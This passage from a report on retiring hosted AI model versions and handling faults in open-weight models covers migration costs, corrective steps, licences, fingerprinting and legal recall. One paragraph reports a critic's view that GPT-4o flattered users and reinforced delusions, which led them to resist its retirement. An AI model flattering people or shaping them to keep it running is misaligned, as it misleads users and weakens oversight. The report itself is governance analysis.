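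Some faults can't wait for the end date, and the customer should decide which ones before anyone is under pressure to keep a service running. If the sorter sent one policyholder's medical report to another, the insurer might switch it off the same day and have clerks sort the post. If errors doubled in the monthly sample, the insurer might bring the migration forward by three months. A spelling mistake in the sorter's notes could wait. The provider needs a rule too. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a version with less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons, but a customer should ask which kinds of fault would lead them to do so. The customer should also rehearse working without the model, because access can end without notice, as it did for Claude Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

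The budget should include the cost of the migration from the start. If moving to a new version costs $18,000 and the insurer expects to do it every two years, it can set aside $750 a month. Otherwise the migration has to compete with other projects for money in the year it falls due, and the managers will be tempted to ask for an extension because the old version seems to work.

Providers can make this easier by giving each version an end date at launch, as Microsoft does. They can also publish the faults they find in old snapshots, so that customers can judge whether to switch early. OpenAI lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date, and Anthropic's customers can export a record of which model each of their programs uses. These tools help when the warning email goes to someone who has left the company. A provider could also switch an old version off for an hour a few weeks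 before its end date, so that forgotten programs fail while there is still time to fix them.

### Whether another year is worth it

To decide whether to keep a version for another year, the customer can compare the cost of migration with the extra harm from staying. Suppose migration takes the insurer's engineer five weeks at $3,000 a week, plus $3,000 worth of checking by clerks, for a total of $18,000. The new version misdirects 0.05% of ordinary letters instead of 0.1%, and 3% of letters from AI assistants instead of 20%. Using the harm formula with 500,000 letters a year, the result depends on the mix of letters the sorter receives.

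| Situation | Harm in a further year with the old version | Harm in that year with the new version | Extra harm from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kinds of letter in the original test | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 5% of letters come from AI assistants | $27,400 | $4,900 | $22,400 |
| The same letters, and the sorter can trigger cancellations | $136,900 | $24,700 | $112,200 |

In the first situation, the insurer would need more than 14 years to recover the cost of migration, so it should stay on the pinned version if it can. It would recover the cost in under ten months in the second situation and in about two months in the third.

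Staying on a pinned version can also cost more. According to Barking Iguana, a personal blog on software, Bedrock's extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If each letter takes 2,000 tokens to read and 20 to answer, a year's letters would cost $6,300. The surcharge is part of that, so it could influence a close decision but wouldn't change any of the rows above.

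The comparison is valid only if staying on the pinned version avoids the $18,000 cost. If the provider will retire that version within the year, the insurer will have to pay the $18,000 anyway, and even a saving of $1,250 is a reason to move early.

The insurer could also ask how long to keep each version in general. Let M be the cost of one migration. Suppose that the old version's extra harm, compared with the newest one, starts at zero and grows by g dollars a year for each year of its age. If the insurer migrates every n years, its average annual cost is

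**M/n + gn/2**

Migrating less often lowers the average yearly cost of migration but raises the average extra harm. The total is lowest when the interval is n = √(2M/g) years. With M = $18,000 and g = $9,000, the best interval is two years, at an average of $18,000 a year. Migrating every year would cost $22,500 a year, and every three years $19,500, so a somewhat wrong interval adds little to the total. If the extra harm grew four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long.

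Real harm won't grow in a straight line, and the formula leaves out disasters. If a single bad decision could be ruinous, the insurer should multiply the chance of such a decision in another year by its cost, then add the result to the harm from ordinary errors.

### The case against forced retirement

The same formula shows why some customers resent the providers' timetables. If a provider retired every version after 14 months, roughly Sonnet 4.5's life on Anthropic's own service, the insurer would pay about $2,700 a year more than if it migrated every two years, its best interval. The X-ray company would lose much more. Suppose its old versions get worse at the same rate, but repeating its formal checks brings the cost of a migration to $288,000. Its best interval would be eight years, at an average of $72,000 a year. Migrating every 14 months would cost it about $252,000 a year.

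Some of the money a company spends on checking each replacement model might improve safety, since each round of checks could find old faults as well as new ones. But a company that no longer wants to pay for these checks can switch to an open-weight model and keep it for as long as it likes. A short retirement schedule, meant to move customers to better models, could therefore push the most careful ones towards copies that no provider can retire. Bedrock plans to stop offering several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 30 March 2027, but its customers can keep running the same weights elsewhere.

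Many GPT-4o users objected to its retirement because they liked the model and felt that its successors were worse company, not because they were worried about broken software or revalidation. VentureBeat reported the reply of one critic, Terre, who argued that GPT-4o tended to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. In his view, the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem, because the model had shaped its users' behaviour in ways that led them to resist its retirement.

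This argument goes too far if it treats all affection for a model as a symptom of flattery. People also protest when a newspaper drops a crossword, and OpenAI accepted some of the users' reasons, such as needing more time to move their creative work. But users may enjoy flattery and never report it as a fault, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that a version is safe to keep. For a model like this, a longer notice period is a better response to the complaint than indefinite service, because it gives people time to adjust while still setting a date for the faulty version to end.

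Anthropic acknowledges several drawbacks of retiring models. Users who value a particular model have to switch to another, and researchers can no longer use it for ongoing or comparative studies. Anthropic also mentions risks to safety and to model welfare, meaning the interests that AI models might have. It has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

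Unlike a model still in service, a model whose weights are only preserved makes no decisions, so its errors harm nobody, however long Anthropic keeps the file. The company's researchers could still load it to study an old fault, or put it back into service if its replacement turned out to be worse. But preservation doesn't help the X-ray company or someone who misses talking to GPT-4o, because they need a model they can use.

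If Anthropic served its past models again, their old faults would return with them, and each model would need a new end date. The company could reduce the harm by offering them only to researchers, or only for conversation without tools. If it published the weights instead, nobody could set an end date for them any longer.

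## Responding to a fault in copies that cannot be recalled

When someone finds a serious fault in published weights, the developer has no retirement date to move earlier and cannot switch the copies off, so it depends on other people to act. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that a popular open-weight model sometimes gives the adult dose of an antibiotic when asked about a small child. The developer can take five steps, roughly in this order.

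| Step | Copies it reaches | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warn known users | Those of registered downloaders, hosts, and the makers of public derivatives | Copies that people passed on privately or built into products |
| Publish a corrected version | Those of operators who hear of it and want it | Derivatives, until their makers repeat their own training; anyone who prefers the old version |
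| Ask hosts to replace or remove the old version | Every copy those hosts serve, and future downloads from them | Copies on private machines and on other websites |
| Supply filters and detection tools | Copies whose operators can't replace the weights yet but can check the outputs | Copies whose operators switch the filter off |
| Strengthen whatever the fault threatens | Every copy, including hostile ones, where the protection is in place | Copies whose outputs never pass through the protection |

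A warning comes first because the developer can send it within hours, while retraining may take weeks. It should give the exact version, a question that exposes the fault, and a precaution to take in the meantime, such as having a person check every dose. A copy may have been renamed or compressed by the time it reaches its user, but the user can still ask the test question and see whether the answer is wrong.

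The developer should replace the old version on its download page with the corrected one, as well as releasing the correction under a new name. The usual software for loading models from Hugging Face fetches the current files unless a programmer specifies an earlier revision, so some operators would get the correction without doing anything. The dental practice would not, because its laptop never downloads the files again. An unannounced replacement can break somebody's software, as hosted updates do, so the developer should announce the change and keep the old weights for researchers who need to study the fault.

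The developer could also publish a small filter that holds back any reply containing both a child's age and a drug dose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that anyone with the weights can disable such a filter, but still recommends filters to prevent accidents and give other developers a starting point. The receptionist at the dental practice has no reason to disable one. Finally, the developer could ask the makers of pharmacy software to reject doses too large for the patient's age, which would catch the mistake whichever copy had made it.

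### When the users want the fault

This order works for faults that users want fixed. If the fault is a dangerous ability, such as being able to break into one brand of hospital database, some users will want to keep it. They will ignore a corrected version, and they can learn from a public warning that their copy has the ability.

The developer should then begin with the last step. It could privately tell the company that makes the database, give it time to repair the flaw and get hospitals to install the repair, and only then publish the details. Waiting is risky because an attacker may already know about the ability while the hospitals don't. If attacks have begun, the developer should warn the hospitals at once.

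How much a response achieves also depends on who is using the model. In the invented example from the earlier calculations, the model's use halves every 180 days and its errors cost $10,000 a day at first. Suppose hosts account for half of that use and replace the model within three days. Operators whom the developer can contact account for another 30% and replace it after 30 days. Nobody reaches the people responsible for the remaining 20%.

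The expected harm falls from $2.6 million to about $620,000, and the copies that nobody reached cause 84% of what is left. Getting the hosts to act in one day instead of three would save only another $10,000. Finding a quarter of the unreached use and correcting it within 30 days would save about $116,000. Once the large hosts have acted, the developer should focus on finding the copies it doesn't know about.

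### Three withdrawals

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. They said in a 16 April post, which Android Authority reproduced, that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it, and 404 Media reported that they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, the websites Microsoft had removed it from.

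Companies were also serving WizardLM-2. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had moved quickly to host it, and Microsoft withdrew the model almost as soon as the service was ready. OctoAI kept it available and published its own toxicity tests. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft had built it from. A customer who saw only that name could have read a warning about WizardLM-2 without realising that it applied to the model she was using.

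Microsoft's withdrawal may still have done some good, since fewer people would have found the copies than the original. Microsoft withdrew the model because a test result was missing, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the model was dangerous. But after only a few hours of publication, Microsoft could no longer decide whether the model stayed available.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for nearly two years before it was withdrawn. In December 2023 a Stanford study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used in training the Stable Diffusion models. IEEE Spectrum described version 1.5 as particularly implicated in producing such material, and named the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai among the platforms hosting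 it.

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, about eight months after the study. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. The company didn't present the removal as a response to the fault, so someone who found the page missing would not have learned why.

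A question on Hugging Face's forum shows the consequences. A user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought that the missing page was a problem with their licence and asked for access. Another user explained that the page was gone and recommended a different one "with the same content", which was another copy of the withdrawn model. A developer that removes weights should leave a page in their place that explains the fault and links to a safer version.

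Google's removal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, was narrower. At the start of November 2025, Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where programmers try out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

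This was a reasonable way to protect people who might mistake Gemma for a reliable source of facts. It did not protect readers of other websites running Gemma, where the model could generate the same false story. In all three cases, the original provider stopped offering the model somewhere, but people could still get it elsewhere.

Removal by one host can even lead users to move a collection of models to another. Researchers who collected data from Civitai found that it had deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media found models of real people from Civitai on Hugging Face, and some users had shared a program that copied models there in batches. A developer asking for removal therefore has to write to all the main hosts on the same day and search for new copies afterwards.

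### How many users take a correction

Nobody appears to have measured what share of an open-weight model's users adopt a corrected version. The best available comparison is with ordinary software. One of the most closely studied cases is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers announced the flaw and published a fix on 7 April 2014.

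In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at first. The figure was 11% two days after the announcement and still 3% almost two months after it. So at least half of the vulnerable sites installed the repair within two days, but between one in 18 and one in eight still hadn't after almost two months.

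The researchers also tested whether warnings helped. Some weeks after the announcement, they looked up contact details for about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable and wrote first to the operators of a randomly chosen group. In a little over a week, operators repaired 39.5% of the servers in that group, compared with 26.8% of the others. Direct warnings raised the repair rate by almost half, even after weeks of news coverage, but most of the operators who received one didn't act in that time.

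Repairs to open-weight models will probably go worse than the Heartbleed repair did. Heartbleed was front-page news, and fixing it changed nothing else about a website. New weights can change every answer a model gives, so a careful operator has to test them first. The insurer allows ten weeks for testing when it moves to a new version. The Heartbleed researchers could also find vulnerable servers by sending each one a harmless message over the internet, but nobody can check a laptop in a dental practice that way.

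Some users reject a correction because they prefer the fault. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on more strictly filtered images. Many users complained that it was worse at generating nudity and copying living artists, and stayed with version 1.5. By the time Runway withdrew version 1.5 almost two years later, Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular tool for generating explicit images.

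A developer could measure uptake of a fix better than anyone does now by publishing the corrected weights under a new name. It could then compare monthly downloads of the two versions and count how many new derivatives used each. Both figures would miss copies that people keep using without downloading the model again, but the developer could learn whether its warning was working early enough to send another if it was not.

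### What a licence can do

A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can't withdraw permission to use it after finding a fault. This standard software licence, which many models carry and which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, gives everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to copy, change and share the work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the licence also leaves no room for rules about use, and often overrides any that a developer adds. Of the models the paper examined, 17.8% had custom licences with rules about use, and another 3.4% were versions of Gemma, for which Google has a separate policy.

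Custom licences can go further. The one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Few licences have a clause so well suited to a fault found after release, but people kept using version 1.5. To enforce the clause, someone would have had to find the users, show which version they were running, and sue them individually.

Licence terms also disappear as people build on a model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied this in a snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. They found 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

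A program classified the licences by looking for prohibitions and for terms such as "surveillance" or "malware" near them. In a sample of 200 licences that a person and a language model had also labelled, 96% of those the program flagged as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones.

Public evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, about 59% of models still show the restriction after one generation, 35% after two and 12% after four. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could use public information to work out whether a restriction applied in only 38% of models after one generation and 9% after seven. They call seven generations the "governance horizon", because by then the share has fallen below a threshold of 20%. The name understates the problem, since outsiders already could not work this out for most models after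 one generation.

The problem was slightly worse when a merged model's parents had conflicting terms. Makers of these models chose a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, against 4.5% when all the parents had restrictive licences. Xu and colleagues caution that differences in the models' ages could explain part of this gap.

They compared the results with PyPI, a public library of Python packages, where each package has a machine-readable list of the others it depends on. Average strictness started at 1 for packages with the strictest sharing terms, fell to 0.42 over two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but it suggests that terms survive longer when a computer carries them forward than when each new author must copy them.

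Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that a platform such as Hugging Face might impose. Requiring models to inherit their parents' terms didn't move the horizon unless the platform enforced the rule for more than half of the models with missing terms. Many families of models had no stated terms to inherit. A rule that required every model to declare its terms, and treated a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had any, moved the average horizon to 8.5 generations at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

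These figures cover one website at one time, and a restriction can remain legally binding after everyone has stopped mentioning it. But a safety warning would have to be passed on in the same way. If the developer adds the antibiotic fault to its model's page, anyone who makes a derivative has to repeat the warning on theirs, and so does anyone who builds on that derivative. Even more is lost when a model goes into a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specially for machine learning survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. It advises developers who need compliance to use contracts or controlled downloads as well as licences.

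*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models from Switzerland. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone downloading them from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the website records their agreement. The policy may be hard to enforce, but the record also identifies people to warn if a fault is found. It would not include anyone who got the weights from them, which the licence allows.

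### Tracing copies and watching them

Xu and colleagues reconstructed the lineage of models from public tags, descriptions and file names, matching models to their parents with about 94% accuracy. A developer could also use this information to list the public derivatives of a faulty model and warn their makers. This would miss anyone who hadn't said where their model came from.

To identify a copy that it cannot recall, a developer can look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's weights or answers that reveals which model it descends from. Some fingerprints occur naturally, and others are watermarks that the developer adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that a determined person can defeat both kinds, though fingerprints make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators afterwards.

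A fingerprint shows where a model came from, but not who is running it or whether the fault survived later training. To check for the fault, the developer would still have to ask the model the test question. Checking a fingerprint also requires having the suspect model or being able to send it requests. A search of every public repository would also produce false alarms. If a fingerprint test wrongly matched one model in a thousand, running it on the 2.1 million repositories in Xu and colleagues' snapshot could produce about 2,100 false matches.

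*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, found the same gaps in monitoring generally. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One paper it cites points out that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them monitor that use and share what they learn. Those companies may be unable to share it, even if they want to, because their records contain personal data.

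Rao and colleagues also describe information sharing about incidents as immature. Workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model that behaves badly, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The report cites earlier research that found no central body to receive reports of misbehaving models and no infrastructure for coordinating a response to a serious flaw.

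This means that a pharmacist who discovers the wrong dose may not know whom to tell. A developer can partly solve this problem for its own model by putting a monitored address for reports on the download page and publishing the reports it receives. The framework also suggests indirect methods, such as testing public derivatives and looking for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. If people keep getting the same wrong dose from a hosted model, similar open-weight models may well have the fault too.

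### Recall by law

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that would affect the whole Union, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. A provider that refuses the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

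Withdrawal makes sense for weights, because the provider can take down its own page and ask hosts to do the same. Recall is harder to apply. The Act defines recall of an AI system as any measure aiming to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, but has no separate definition for a model. Returning a file also leaves the sender with a copy.

The phrase "aiming to" may matter a good deal, because a provider could perhaps satisfy the Commission by warning users, asking them to delete the old weights and offering new ones, even if thousands of copies kept running. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for failing to do the impossible. A sensible request would therefore list specific actions and dates, like the five steps above, and ask the provider to report how many users responded.

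The power also applies only to the provider, not to everyone who holds a copy. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or how much risk it poses. As a guide, the Commission suggested in 2025 that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities can separately order a business to correct a particular AI system or take it out of service. They could act against a hospital that kept using a faulty model, but only if they knew about it.

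According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about risks, because misuse is hard to monitor after release.

Liability might persuade some businesses to install a correction without being ordered to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies distributing open-weight models commercially should be proportionately liable for harm they could have foreseen, following the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software. The insurer's telephone supplier would then have a good reason to read the original developer's warnings, though a hobbyist who puts a copy online for free would have much less to lose.

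### Where export controls can act

An export-control order took Claude Fable 5 out of service within hours. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

The controls worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic held the only copies and could refuse requests. A government could similarly require a licence before a developer published a model's weights, or restrict sales of the chips that run the largest models. After publication, the government has no exporter to stop. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also exempted published weights from new controls on AI models, judging that their economic and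 social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. The government dropped those controls a few months later.

American rules have even less effect on weights that a Chinese company publishes. The United States could reduce domestic use by forbidding American hosts to serve them, but hosts in other countries could continue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares open weights to encryption software rather than to uranium centrifuges, because anyone can copy the weights instantly. It argues that closing access on its own only moves the problem to places where governments can see it less well.

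An export order is also a poor remedy for most faults. It would stop some foreigners from getting the model that gives the wrong dose of an antibiotic, but it would leave every copy inside the country unchanged.

### Do outsiders repair open models faster?

There is a serious case for expecting open weights to bring quicker repairs. If only the developer has the weights, only the developer can correct them, and it may be busy or reluctant to admit the fault. With open weights, the pharmacist could take the problem to a university, whose researchers could find the cause, train a corrected version and publish it the same month, even if the developer had gone out of business.

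*Public Safety*, from a 2024 review of open weights by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argues that more people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses, write patches and design safeguards for particular uses. For example, someone building an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health advice that a general developer might never think of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research arguing that people find and fix flaws in open models sooner, but adds that this depends on their having the skills and coordination to do so.

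There is good evidence that outsiders find faults. In March 2024 Daniel Han, a co-founder of Unsloth, which makes software for training models, found eight bugs in the programs used to run and train Gemma. Programmers then corrected the widely used libraries, and everyone who updated them got the fixes without any change to the weights. Many faults in open models are probably software faults like these, which are the easiest to repair.

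The record is weaker for faults in the weights themselves. Outsiders at Stanford discovered the images of abuse in LAION-5B, which led the organisation behind the dataset to prepare a cleaned version within nine months, by the end of August 2024. But cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the study, praised the improvement and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after that.

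NTIA also expects developers to use outside auditors' findings to improve a model's next version. This helps people who move to that version, but it leaves k unchanged for anyone who keeps the old one. The same thing happened with Heartbleed, a flaw that outsiders found in the open-source library OpenSSL. A repair was ready on the day the flaw was announced, but some servers stayed vulnerable for months because nobody installed the repair.

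Openness probably shortens the time between the discovery of a fault and the first correct repair, especially when the developer is slow. There is little evidence that it shortens the time the repair then takes to reach every copy, which is most of the delay for a deployment that nobody is watching. An assessor who hears that "the community will fix it" should ask who in the community will tell operators, such as a dental practice, about the repair.

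### Weights that need permission to run

Some researchers would like to publish weights that work only with authorisation. The developer would encrypt the weights, and a chip would unlock them only after receiving a key. The key could expire, and the developer could refuse to renew it for a faulty version.

In the invented example, if the developer stopped renewing a 90-day key, the model could make at most about 7.6 billion more decisions, compared with 26 billion if nobody could stop it. The expected harm would fall from $2.6 million to about $760,000. People could keep their data on their own machines and still have something close to a hosted model's retirement date.

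They would lose much of their independence, though. A company that chose open weights to avoid what happened to Fable 5's customers would again depend on someone else's permission. A machine with no internet connection would need another way to get its keys. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours moving control to the hardware, but only with safeguards against governments using it for censorship or repression. Several countries would have to agree before anyone activated a restriction, a public log would record each use, and the powers would expire unless renewed.

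The technical problem is also severe. The chip has to decrypt the weights to run them, and if one skilled team copied them at that moment, it could publish a version that needed no key. The scheme would then restrain only people who chose to keep using the locked version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls these approaches promising in concept but says that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. They would also need suitable chips in the machines people use, and they can't be added to copies already downloaded in unlocked form.
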